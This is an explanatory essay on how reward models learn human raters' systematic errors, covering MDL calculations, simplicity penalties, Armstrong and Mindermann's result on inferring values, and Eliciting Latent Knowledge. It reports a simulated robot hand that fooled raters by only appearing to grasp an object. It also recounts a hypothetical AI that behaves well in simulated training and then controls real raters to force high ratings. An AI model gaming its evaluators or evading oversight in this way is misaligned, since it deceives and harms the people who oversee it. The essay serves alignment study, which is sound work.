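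In *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018), two of the real annotators tended to label street photographs as "inside city". The model received the annotators' identities and estimated how often each one gave each answer for each true category. When the majority labeled one street photograph "inside city", the model accounted for this habit and correctly inferred "street". It failed on another photograph, apparently because it had too little evidence about the annotators. The study raises the question of how many labels per annotator such a method needs, which is 128 in the invented example above.

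### Compressible errors and incompressible values

In these examples, an error counts as noise when describing it takes at least as many bits as the description saves. Algorithmic statistics separates what we can compress from what we can't, whether or not it is correct, so a wrong label can be part of the structure, as the shared error is.

A correct label can also count as noise. Suppose the errors are random slips again, but 200 of the 1,000 bits in the intended rule describe an exception for people in crisis. The exception reverses the verdict in 50 of the 10,000 comparisons. Removing it shortens the model by 200 bits and lengthens the code for the labels by only about 127 bits. The shortest code therefore omits the exception and treats these 50 labels as noise, although most of them are correct. Including the exception would shorten the total code only with about 16,000 comparisons or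 more, however much it matters to the people concerned.

Once the model has learned the shared error, we also can't identify it from code lengths. The shortest description of the data with the error is 1,200 bits long, but we can't tell from that total that 200 of those bits describe the error. To remove the error, we would need information beyond the code length.

### Yudkowsky's argument and the robot hand

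The calculation for the shared error agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that the best predictor of human ratings will predict the raters' systematic errors. In MIRI's edition of his list, he argues that learning human feedback faithfully means learning an unfaithful description of human preferences, and that if an AI system perfectly learned and maximised the ratings, people would die. He thinks a better learning algorithm would not remove the problem, because the problem lies in the world and not in the algorithm.

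The calculation supports the first part of this argument if the error has a short enough description and the learner can find it. It doesn't show whether maximising the ratings would be fatal, but it helps explain a contrast that Yudkowsky draws elsewhere in the list. Training can correct a system's false belief because its predictions fail, but it has no similar way to correct wrong values in a system that still does well on the training cases. A reward model that predicts a rater's mistake is correct about the rater, so more ratings of the same kind will only confirm that prediction.

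An experiment with a simulated robot hand shows how raters' mistakes can shape what a system learns to do. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system, built with DeepMind, that learned tasks by having a person compare short video clips of its behaviour. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

When the task was to grasp an object, the robot instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The raters' error has a short description, since they judged the grasp by how it looked from one angle. "Looks like a grasp from the camera" predicts such ratings better than "is a grasp". OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth, so the learner did not have to ignore their errors.

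The robot hand illustrates a wider problem, in which the people who evaluate an AI system see only part of what it does. Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, interviews one of the researchers who developed a theory of this problem. These researchers use the term "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that leads people to overestimate the system's performance.

### How dangerous is a learned error?

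In the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss Yudkowsky's argument. Tyre accepts that biased ratings would make a reward model wrong in some places, and that we would lose something of value there. But he doesn't see why a model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic.

Wentworth replies that a slightly inaccurate reward model is fine as long as it is roughly right everywhere. He thinks "bias" is a misleading word for the problem because it suggests a small deviation, while human ratings can be very far from what people want in some situations. In one of his examples, queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it, so a rating given afterwards is a poor guide to the experience. Such gaps would do limited damage under mild optimisation, but a powerful system would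 look for the situations where they are largest.

Optimisation can make a rare error common, as another original calculation shows. Suppose one output in a hundred exploits a shared error and scores higher than every output that doesn't. If we draw 100 outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, it will exploit the error 63% of the time. With 500 draws, this rises to 99%. The share of affected labels in the training data is therefore a poor guide to the share of affected outputs after optimisation.

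How much harm this does depends on what the exploiting outputs are like. One commenter on the dialogue writes the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and cites theorems about what happens to $V$ under selection for ever higher $U$. If $V$ has heavier tails than $X$, meaning that extreme values of $V$ are less rare, the expected $V$ grows without limit. The same can happen if both have light tails and are independent. Another commenter objects that the error usually depends on the true value, so we can't treat it as a separate disturbance. The first agrees that independence is a very strong assumption. That assumption is especially doubtful for shared errors. By definition, these follow some feature of the outputs, and an optimiser can increase that feature while lowering quality.

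Wentworth's more serious scenarios assume an AI system that forms its own concepts and pursues one of them as a goal. He expects it to have a reasonable concept of human happiness and a concept of the rating process. When happiness and high ratings conflict in training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward, so he expects training to favour that goal. Once deployed, the system might fill the database with positive ratings, or lock the raters into mechanical suits that make them press the thumbs-up button.

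Tyre objects that raters would penalise such plans if they came up in simulated training. Wentworth answers that an accurate model of training would include the real raters outside the simulation. A system with such a model would avoid the plan in simulation, where the raters would give it a bad rating, and then carry it out in the real world, where it could control them. Tyre still suspects that simpler motives from early training, such as not hurting people, might survive. He ends up finding the argument plausible but remains wary of predictions about very advanced systems. Wentworth also points out that Yudkowsky's argument covers only what would happen if an AI system optimised hard for human ratings, and leaves open whether training would produce such a system.

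Zack M. Davis questions the argument in a different way in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist cites experiments in which neural networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. This worked as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. The optimist asks why biased ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance instead of death.

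The condition in that result matters. If the noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each wrong digit gets two labels in 21 and the correct digit gets three, so the correct digit is still the most common label. This resembles the cases above in which raters slip at random or err 40% of the time. The result does not extend to a shared error that makes the wrong output the majority choice in a recognisable group of comparisons.

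The optimist's other example is more relevant to errors of that kind. An agent in a video game learned to run to the right-hand edge of the level because the coin it was supposed to collect had always been there. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training episodes was enough to teach it the correct behaviour. So a modest amount of data that distinguishes the intended rule from its rival can make a large difference, if developers know which cases to add. The pessimist replies that the failure was easy to explain afterwards, and asks whether anyone could have predicted it. The pessimist thinks developers would have to predict such failures in very powerful systems.

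Some researchers at AI companies accept that raters make systematic errors but are less sure that this leads to disaster. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects the views of eight team members. One mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's point but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the remaining errors. Another agreed with the literal statement but was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback.

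In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, also says he expects people to anticipate problems. He thinks researchers can already improve their methods for overseeing systems more capable than humans, but he sees some risk that good behaviour won't continue once AI systems are powerful enough to take control. Wiblin challenges the case for optimism, and they discuss why aligning current systems successfully isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones.

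The robot hand example partly supports Shah's view, because the developers noticed the trick and found an easy remedy. They knew what a real grasp was, so they could tell that the raters had been fooled. Developers who share their raters' blind spot will find the error much harder to notice, and the reward model's log loss won't reveal it, because the loss falls as the model learns to predict the mistake.

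## Would a stronger preference for simple rules leave the errors out?

Ordinary MDL learns any regularity that saves more bits of noise than it takes to describe. We can raise this requirement by multiplying the length of the model by a number $\lambda$, the simplicity weight, before we add the noise:

$$\lambda\, L(M) + L(x \mid M)$$

At a weight of 2, a regularity has to save two bits of noise for each bit of its description. Suppose the shared error in the running example of 10,000 comparisons takes 3,000 bits to describe instead of 200. Ordinary MDL still learns the error, because the intended rule and the error together take 4,000 bits, while the intended rule with its noise takes 5,690. At a weight of 2, the first total rises to 8,000 and the second to 6,690, so the learner keeps the intended rule alone and treats the wrong labels as noise.

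### A proposal about learning from a fallible teacher

A commenter in a 2026 forum discussion proposed a heavier penalty of this kind. The commenter wanted to know how people learn what someone means by a word without learning to predict what that person would say. If a teacher shows us pictures and tells us which contain dogs, we can learn to recognise dogs without repeating the teacher's mistakes, but an ideal predictor of the teacher's labels would repeat them. The commenter thinks this problem affects almost every method that relies on human feedback, including RLHF.

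The commenter wants the learner to choose a simple rule that explains most of the labels, even when the mistakes also have an explanation. A rule that never allows for mistakes would give the wrong labels zero probability, which makes the log loss infinite. The proposal therefore adds a fixed rate of random errors to the rule and gives the log loss less weight than the length of the program. Only the ratio between the two weights matters, so this is the same as raising the simplicity weight.

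The commenter also considered a fixed limit on the model's length, but disliked it because a wrong limit would produce nonsense. In the example, any limit from 1,000 to 3,999 bits would admit the intended rule and exclude the error, but developers would have to know roughly how long the intended rule is.

### Solomonoff induction and the universal program

The proposal is to use a stronger preference for simplicity than Solomonoff induction does. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes Solomonoff induction as a theoretical ideal for predicting sequences generated by a computable process. The method weights hypotheses by their simplicity and updates the weights by Bayesian reasoning as data arrive.

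In a common version, each hypothesis is a program, and a program of $L$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-L}$. The overall prediction is the average of the programs' predictions, using their current weights. Programs that predicted the data well gain weight relative to the others. The negative logarithm of a program's starting weight times the probability it gave to the data is its length plus its log loss. This sum is the two-part code with a simplicity weight of 1. With a simplicity weight of 2, each extra bit divides a program's starting weight by four instead of two.

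A second commenter objected that a hypothesis can itself be a universal distribution, which averages over all programs with the ordinary penalty. The program for such a distribution is short, so a steeper penalty hardly affects it, and it still learns whatever ordinary Solomonoff induction would learn.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a theorem that shows how well this works. Let $\xi$ be an average over many hypotheses $\mu_i$ with starting weights $w_i$. Because the average includes every hypothesis, it gives any data $x$ a probability of at least $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms, we get

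$$-\log \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log \mu_i(x) - \log w_i$$

The total log loss of the average exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most $-\log w_i$ bits, however long the data are. With the starting weights above, this excess is at most the program's length.

We can apply this to the example. The program that contains the intended rule and the error is 4,000 bits long and predicts every label, so its log loss is zero. A universal program therefore has a log loss of at most 4,000 bits on the same labels. If the universal program takes 100 bits to write, which is an assumption made for illustration, its total at a weight of 2 is at most

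$$2 \times 100 + 4{,}000 = 4{,}200 \text{ bits}$$

The intended rule comes to 6,690 bits, so the learner selects the universal program. Raising the weight further doesn't help, because the universal program is shorter than the intended rule and also has less noise. The universal program has the lowest total at every weight from just over 1 up to 60, and beyond that a coin flip does.

For roughly the first 1,900 labels, the universal program does little better than chance. By then the intended rule has saved enough bits to make up for its length, and the program starts to follow it. After about 6,400 labels, modeling the error has also saved enough bits to make up for the added length, and from then on the program predicts the raters' mistakes. The program has to learn all 4,000 bits from the labels, but they appear in the total as log loss, which the heavier penalty does not affect.

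No computable predictor can match every other computable predictor in this way. Sterkenburg presents a simple version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's proof. Given any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence in which each bit is one the predictor considered at most 50% likely. The predictor never learns this sequence's pattern, even though the pattern is computable. But the objection requires much less than a universal predictor. A program that averages only over programs of limited length and running time is computable, and stating suitable limits may take only a few more bits.

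The objection also affects the earlier examples, even at a weight of 1. The universal program's total of 4,100 bits is only 100 bits above the shortest description, and constants of this kind don't matter in the theory. If a model may be any distribution over whole strings of labels, the minimal sufficient statistic could be something like the universal program. The contents of both rules would then count as noise, as did the contents of the 400-bit block repeated five times. To count the rules as structure, we have to require the model to predict each label from its own comparison alone.

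### Predicting each label separately

The proposer accepted the objection for sequences and had already noted a similar problem there, but hoped that learning a function would be different. In the function version, a hypothesis is a program that takes one input and returns a probability for each possible label. Each input gets its own random bits, so a program can't use one random choice to coordinate its answers to different inputs.

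We can see why this matters by comparing two ways of averaging over programs. Let $c_t$ be the $t$-th comparison, $y_t$ its label, and $p_i(y_t \mid c_t)$ the probability that program $i$ gives to that label. In sequence prediction, the universal program gives the labels the probability

$$\sum_i w_i \prod_t p_i(y_t \mid c_t)$$

This amounts to drawing one program at random and using it for every label. The early labels are evidence about which program was drawn, and that evidence improves the later predictions. If each comparison has its own private randomness, the corresponding probability is

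$$\prod_t \sum_i w_i\, p_i(y_t \mid c_t)$$

When each label comes from a separate draw, earlier labels give no information about later ones, so the 4,000-bit program keeps its starting weight of $2^{-4000}$ in every draw. In the sequence case, the theorem limits the excess to 4,000 bits over the whole dataset, but here the same reasoning limits it only to 4,000 bits per label, which is useless. The average mostly reflects the shortest programs, so it would probably do little better than a coin flip. A program that predicts the raters' mistakes has to contain the information about them, so the heavier penalty applies to it.

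A trained reward model fits this description, because it scores an output from the prompt and the output alone. By contrast, a language model that reads a list of earlier labelled comparisons before it judges a new one is predicting a sequence, and could learn the raters' errors from the list. The code that trains a reward model is also a fairly short program that learns from labels, so applying the penalty to that code would let the errors back in. The penalty has to apply to the trained model.

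The proposer had not spent much time looking for counterexamples or a proof, and allowed that someone might still construct a universal hypothesis for the function case or find some other flaw. They called their example "somewhat cherry-picked" and thought a steeper penalty was very unlikely to come close to a full solution. They hoped only that it would work in some toy cases.

In the comment that first set out the proposal, the proposer also suggested that people use what they already know about a concept. For example, knowing that it usually helps to study examples of something abstract can let us notice when a teacher has wrongly called something abstract or concrete. A penalty on length does not use such knowledge.

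### When some weight selects the intended rule

The proposer argued that the intended rule could be the best choice at some weight, but did not work out when. The following derivation is original to this reference. It assumes $n$ comparisons, an intended rule of $k$ bits, a share $r$ of wrong labels, and a description of $e$ bits that predicts exactly which labels are wrong. $H(r)$ is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per label needed to record which labels are wrong if they follow no pattern:

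$$H(r) = -r \log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2 (1-r)$$

At an error rate of 10% this is 0.469, the figure used in the earlier calculations. The learner chooses among three models:

| Model | Total at weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | $n$ |
| Intended rule, with errors as noise | $\lambda k + nH(r)$ |
| Intended rule and errors | $\lambda (k+e)$ |

The intended rule has a lower total than the coin flip if $\lambda < n(1-H(r))/k$. It has a lower total than the model that learns the errors if $\lambda > nH(r)/e$. Some weight meets both conditions only if

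$$\frac{e}{k} > \frac{H(r)}{1-H(r)}$$

The number of comparisons cancels out. Whether a suitable weight exists depends only on the error rate and on how long the description of the errors is relative to the intended rule.

| Share of wrong labels | Smallest ratio $e/k$ | Shortest error that some weight can exclude, if the rule takes 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 88 bits |
| 5% | 0.40 | 401 bits |
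| 10% | 0.88 | 883 bits |
| 20% | 2.60 | 2,596 bits |

The threshold rises quickly because each extra wrong label makes the intended rule less useful for prediction and the description of the errors more useful. At an error rate of about 11%, the errors have to be as complex as the intended rule to reach the threshold.

In the running example, the intended rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and saves 5,310 bits of noise, or 5.31 bits per bit of description. The error takes 3,000 bits to describe and saves 4,690, or 1.56 per bit. Any weight on description length between 1.56 and 5.31 therefore keeps the rule and leaves out the error.

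If the error takes only 200 bits to describe, it saves 23.5 bits for each of those bits, far more than the rule does, and no weight keeps the rule while leaving out the error. The learner includes the error at every weight up to 8.33, and above that it drops both and chooses the coin flip. An error like "raters favour longer answers" has a short description, so a heavier penalty is unlikely to remove it unless it spoils very few labels.

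### What the derivation assumes

The coin flip takes one bit per label only if the two labels are equally common. In preference data, developers can ensure this by randomly choosing which output to show on the left. In other tasks the labels may be unbalanced, which makes them easier to predict without any rule. Suppose people label 20% of a set of pictures as containing dogs, and mislabel 10% of the pictures with dogs and 10% of those without. The smallest ratio then rises from 0.88 to 1.85, because there is less left for the intended rule to explain.

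The derivation also assumes that every wrong label belongs to the shared error. Random slips make the condition easier to meet because they reduce the error's savings more than those of the other regularity. If raters also slip on 20% of the labels at random, the smallest ratio for a shared error that affects 10% of comparisons falls from 0.88 to about 0.60.

The most doubtful assumption is that the learner must learn all of the error or none of it. A complex error may have a simple core. Suppose 200 of the error's 3,000 bits predict half of the wrong labels. Including this core saves about 1,860 bits of noise, or 9.3 for each bit of the core, so any weight low enough to keep the intended rule also keeps the core. At a weight of 2, the intended rule with the core takes about 5,230 bits, compared with 6,690 for the intended rule alone. The remaining 2,800 bits of the error save only about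 one bit each, so the learner omits them. In this case, a stronger preference for simple rules removes the complicated details of the raters' mistake but leaves its simplest part in the reward model.

### Crude rules

Heavy penalties also favour rules that are much simpler than the intended one. Suppose we add a 20-bit rule that matches 65% of the labels. A model with this rule needs 0.934 bits of noise per label, or 9,341 bits for all the labels. The table gives the totals for the 3,000-bit error without a simple core.

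| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crude rule | 9,361 | 9,381 | 9,441 |
| Intended rule | 5,690 | 6,690 | 9,690 |
| Intended rule and errors | 4,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

The model that learns the errors has the lowest total at a weight of 1, the intended rule at 2, and the crude rule at 5. The intended rule has the lowest total only at weights between 1.56 and 4.75. Above 4.75, the crude rule has the lowest total until the coin flip replaces it at a weight of 33.

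A more accurate crude rule narrows the range of suitable weights further. If the 20-bit rule matched 80% of the labels, it would overtake the intended rule at a weight of 2.58. If it matched 85%, no weight would be suitable, even though the intended rule matches 90%.

The crude rule may also be the bias that developers want to remove. If raters choose the longer answer in 65% of comparisons, the 20-bit rule could be "choose the longer answer". A weight of 5 would then produce a reward model that scores answers only by length.

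### Why the weight must grow with the dataset

The limits on the weight are proportional to the number of comparisons. With 100,000 comparisons instead of 10,000, the range for the running example rises from 1.56–4.75 to 15.6–47.5. A rule takes the same number of bits to describe regardless of the amount of data, but it reduces the noise further with each comparison it helps to predict. A learner with any fixed weight will therefore learn the error if it has enough data. For example, a weight of 2 selects the intended rule only if the dataset has between about 4,200 and 12,800 comparisons.

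The proposer also noticed this and pointed out that in Bayesian terms it means choosing a stronger prior for a larger dataset. A Bayesian normally fixes the prior before seeing the data and expects its influence to fade as evidence accumulates. Barron and Cover's theorem, which guarantees that two-part MDL eventually finds the distribution behind the data, relies on this fading. But here that distribution includes the raters' shared error, so the penalty has to grow with the dataset to stop the learner from finding it.

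A growing penalty also keeps out rare but correct parts of the intended rule. Ordinary MDL would include the exception for people in crisis, described earlier, after about 16,000 comparisons. If the weight grows in proportion to the data and stays high enough to exclude the 3,000-bit error, the exception will never be included, because it saves less per bit than the error does.

*Low Temperature Solomonoff Induction* considers the same steeper penalty for a different purpose. It calls this "lowering the temperature", where the temperature is one divided by the simplicity weight. It proposes using Solomonoff induction to predict the risks in another system's plans. A hypothesis that describes an agent with its own goals might be only one bit longer than an accurate model of the world without the agent. A steeper penalty would make the agent's share of the prediction very small.

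The post argues against strengthening the preference for simple rules, partly because the results would then depend on arbitrary choices about how to write programs. Suppose we can add one meaningless bit to the end of a program, which gives two longer versions. If the weight on simplicity is 1, each version has half the original's prior probability, so together they count for as much as the original. If the weight is 2, each has a quarter, so together they count for only half as much. We would have to decide whether they are separate programs or variants of one, and the predictions would depend on our decision.

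A higher weight also makes the choice of programming language matter more. Suppose the intended rule takes 700 bits more in a second language, while the other relevant lengths stay the same. At a weight of 1, the intended rule still has a much lower total than the crude rule. But at a weight of 4, the extra bits raise its total from 8,690 to 11,490, above the crude rule's 9,421. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, a fixed difference like this matters less as data accumulate. If the weight grows in proportion to the dataset, the effect of the difference grows at the same rate and never becomes negligible.

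The post also warns that data that were just enough to learn the correct hypothesis may not be enough after the penalty increases. In the running example, the intended rule needs about 1,900 comparisons to beat the coin flip at a weight of 1 and about 3,800 at a weight of 2.

### Choosing the weight

To calculate a suitable weight, developers would need to know roughly how many labels are wrong and how long the descriptions of the intended rule and the error are. If they knew that much about the errors, they could probably correct some of them directly. Developers usually set such a number by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts labels held back from training. That would fail here because the same raters produced the held-back labels. A model that has learned their shared error will predict those labels best, so the test would favour a weight that is too low.

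The proposer suggested plotting the remaining noise against model length and looking for the point where the slope changes, which is a corner in the structure function. This works for the 3,000-bit error. The noise falls by an average of 5.31 bits for each bit added to the model up to 1,000 bits, and by 1.56 bits after that, so the corner is at the intended rule. But if the error has a 200-bit core, the corner moves to 1,200 bits, and the model there contains both the intended rule and the core of the raters' error.

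## Can simplicity tell what raters value from the mistakes they make?

Suppose developers know the structured part of the labels perfectly. In the running example, they have a 1,200-bit rule that predicts all 10,000 labels, including the 1,000 that are wrong because of an error raters share. They still have to decide which part of the rule describes what raters value and which part describes the mistakes raters make. They found the rule by preferring short descriptions, so they might be able to find the right way to divide it by doing the same.

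Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity is not enough to tell what people value from the mistakes they make. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. Most methods in that field assume that people choose the best action, apart from some random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what we can infer if we drop this assumption and rely on simplicity instead.

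### Planners and rewards

They describe a person by two functions. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies the person's action in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including their biases. If $\pi$ is the policy that we observe, the pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with it when

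$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer can't help.

They don't discuss raters, but the description applies easily to them. A situation is a comparison between two outputs, and an action is choosing the left or the right one. $R$ is what the rater values, $p$ is the judgment process that turns those values into labels, and $\pi$ is the 1,200-bit rule. Developers want $R$, but a reward model learns $\pi$ from the labels.

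### Any values fit any labels

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Any values are therefore compatible with a rater's labels. A rater who always marks the more accurate answer may value accuracy, value falsehood but judge badly, or care about nothing.

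An AI system that acts on a wrong guess about $R$ can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this damage by regret, the difference in value between the best policy and the one the system follows. They apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. For example, suppose a system must choose between two options, one worth 1 and the other −1, so that choosing wrongly loses 2. If it doesn't know which is which, it can toss a coin and lose 1 on average, half the worst possible loss, but no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

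This isn't surprising without any assumption about the planner. One reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) for the machine-learning conference NIPS saw little new in this theorem compared with Everitt's, and considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

### Three degenerate explanations

A preference for simple hypotheses usually gets around theorems of this kind, since it lets us favour some explanations before we see any data. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore rank the compatible pairs by Kolmogorov complexity. They find three pairs that explain nothing about the person but are about as simple as any explanation can be:

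- The planner returns $\pi$ regardless of the reward function, and the reward function is zero everywhere. For raters, this means that they value nothing and label by fixed habit.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. On this account raters never make mistakes, and they value exactly what they choose.
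- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Here raters dislike everything they choose and choose it because they always pick the worst option.

These pairs are simple because we can build them from any compatible pair, including the true one, using short programs. A very short program computes the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program then builds any of the three degenerate pairs from the policy. For instance, picking the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

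We can work this out for the running example, in which the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and the shared error takes 200. The table is original to this reference. We assume that these two rules are the shortest description of the labels, and we ignore the few bits needed for an instruction such as "choose the better output".

| Explanation of the labels | Bits for the values | Bits for the judgment process | Total |
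|---|---|---|---|
| Raters value what the intended rule describes, and the shared error distorts their judgment | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Raters value exactly what they choose | 1,200 | about 0 | 1,200 |
| Raters value nothing and label by habit | about 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Raters value the opposite of what they choose, and always choose the worse output | 1,200 | about 0 | 1,200 |
| Raters value the opposite of the intended rule, choose backwards, and also make the shared error | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

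All five explanations predict the same labels and have the same length. A language model that maximised the values in the second row would exploit the shared error. The values in the third row would give it no goal, and those in the last two would lead it to look for outputs that raters reject.

The last row is an instance of a more general result. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner $-p$ that reverses the reward function and then plans as $p$ would. Reversing the reward function twice restores it, so

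$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Each minus sign takes only a few bits to describe, so however complicated the true account of a person is, there is another of nearly the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann prove

These claims about complexity depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program. They therefore call a language reasonable if turning any compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one adds at most $c$ bits, where $c$ is a number they "feel is intuitively low enough". For such a language, they prove that the three degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest compatible pair, and that reversing both parts of a pair changes its complexity by at most $c$ bits. They call the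 same claims semi-formal when "reasonable" has only its everyday meaning.

One reviewer of the NIPS submission wanted an upper limit on the constant. The number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the constant, so a large one would make the result much less impressive. The constant should be small in an ordinary programming language because the operations are basic.

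Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. If we also penalise running time, the pair in which the person values nothing still scores well because it takes barely longer to run than the policy. We could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we can combine them, using one in some situations and another in the rest, to get any balance of complexity between planner and reward function.

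Weighting the values and the judgment process differently doesn't work in the running example either. If bits in the judgment process count double, the intended explanation rises to 1,400 bits, while the claim that raters value exactly what they choose stays at 1,200. If bits in the values count double, the intended explanation rises to 2,200 bits, while the claim that raters value nothing stays at 1,200. Every explanation in the table divides the same 1,200 bits between the two parts, so under any unequal weighting, the lowest total comes from putting all of them in the part with the lower weight.

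### Is the true explanation also more complex?

In the table, the intended explanation is as simple as its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that in reality it would be more complex than they are, but their argument is mostly qualitative.

Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that a sensible account of human bias needs a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. An account of the person's values has to include how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. Judgments about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures and individuals, and even one person's view of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They conclude that any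 particular account contains many choices that behaviour alone doesn't settle, and add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

A critic replied on an internet forum that none of this shows the true pair to be more complex than the policy. The policy is complex too, so a very complex true pair may still be the shortest way to generate it. The pair's extra information doesn't matter, because every program that generates the policy contains information that the policy lacks. The critic also thought that the same argument would show that simplicity can't find the real laws of physics, though most people trust it to do so. We can explain the history of the universe by physical laws and initial conditions, or by an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens.

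Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances. Predicting a person this way requires only the policy, which he agrees simplicity can find. Dividing the policy into values and biases is a further step. The true pair must generate both the person's behaviour and a detailed account of their biases. This takes more bits than generating the behaviour alone, unless some short program can work out the biases from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. The critic thought this argument assumed the point in dispute.

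The critic seems right that the conjecture remains unproved, but that offers little reassurance to developers who want to identify raters' values. In the table, the intended explanation is as short as any description of the labels, which the critic considers possible, and simplicity still doesn't select it.

Another participant suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Armstrong replied that such a statement is one more piece of behaviour, and that we need to know whether the speaker is sincere and well informed before we can use it. Raters could likewise tell developers that they regret choosing an answer for its length, but that explanation would come from a fallible judgment process, just as their labels do.

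### Why bias is worse than noise

Few developers would believe that raters want the opposite of what they choose, but it is much harder to tell whether raters value a feature or are misled by it. Armstrong has also argued that bias causes far more trouble here than noise, using anchoring as an example.

Imagine a person who values a cordless keyboard at \$25. When asked for a price, the person gives this value plus random noise with a standard deviation of \$5. If the person first hears a two-digit number $s$, the price shifts to

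$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 25 + \tfrac{1}{4}\, s + \text{noise}$$

The simplest explanation, that the keyboard is worth \$25 to the person and the answers are noisy, fails as the data accumulate because the average price is about \$31 and the answers vary with $s$. By a calculation original to this reference, if $s$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, ignoring its influence adds about 2.6 bits per answer to the code. If describing the anchoring takes 100 bits, including that description shortens the total code after about 39 answers.

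We can say that the person values the keyboard at \$25 and has an anchoring bias, or that they have no bias and really value keyboards more after hearing a high number. The two accounts have the same complexity and predict the same prices. This problem doesn't arise with pure noise, because the person's values alone explain every pattern in the answers. A bias is a pattern, so it counts as structure, and we have to assign it to either the values or the judgment process.

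Armstrong considers penalising complexity in the planner more heavily than in the reward function. He objects that this would still leave the problem of preferences that really are complex, such as those in cooking and music. In the keyboard example, such a penalty would also favour the wrong account, because describing the anchoring as a value would be penalised less than describing it as a bias.

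Simplicity seems to reveal what people want in some cases. The critic describes someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously. We could explain this as sincere concern distorted by a series of biases, or more simply as a wish to appear caring. Many people would accept the simpler explanation. But if we apply the same reasoning to raters who say they want accuracy but keep choosing assertive answers, we will conclude that they value assertiveness.

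### Predicting the rater or reporting the facts

The same difficulty appears when an AI system knows more than the people who train it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault will show if the system carries out a plan, and people use the forecast to decide whether to approve the plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to forecast the picture correctly.

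The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, using cases in which people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that could result. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For instance, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator would find the diamond in that record and report that it is in a robber's bag. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer, so it would report that the diamond is safe whenever the video makes it look safe.

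Both reporters answer correctly in the easy cases, so the training data may not distinguish them. Where people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator because it predicts those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, since they consider the problem serious enough without them.

Simplicity may also favour the human simulator. The analysis assumes that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables and the probabilities that connect them. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, written for a contest on the problem, describes the problem as especially hard when the human's network is simpler than the predictor's and the two represent the world so differently that translating between them is very complex. The human simulator's length depends only on the human's network, while the direct translator can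 become longer, with no obvious limit, as the predictor grows more sophisticated.

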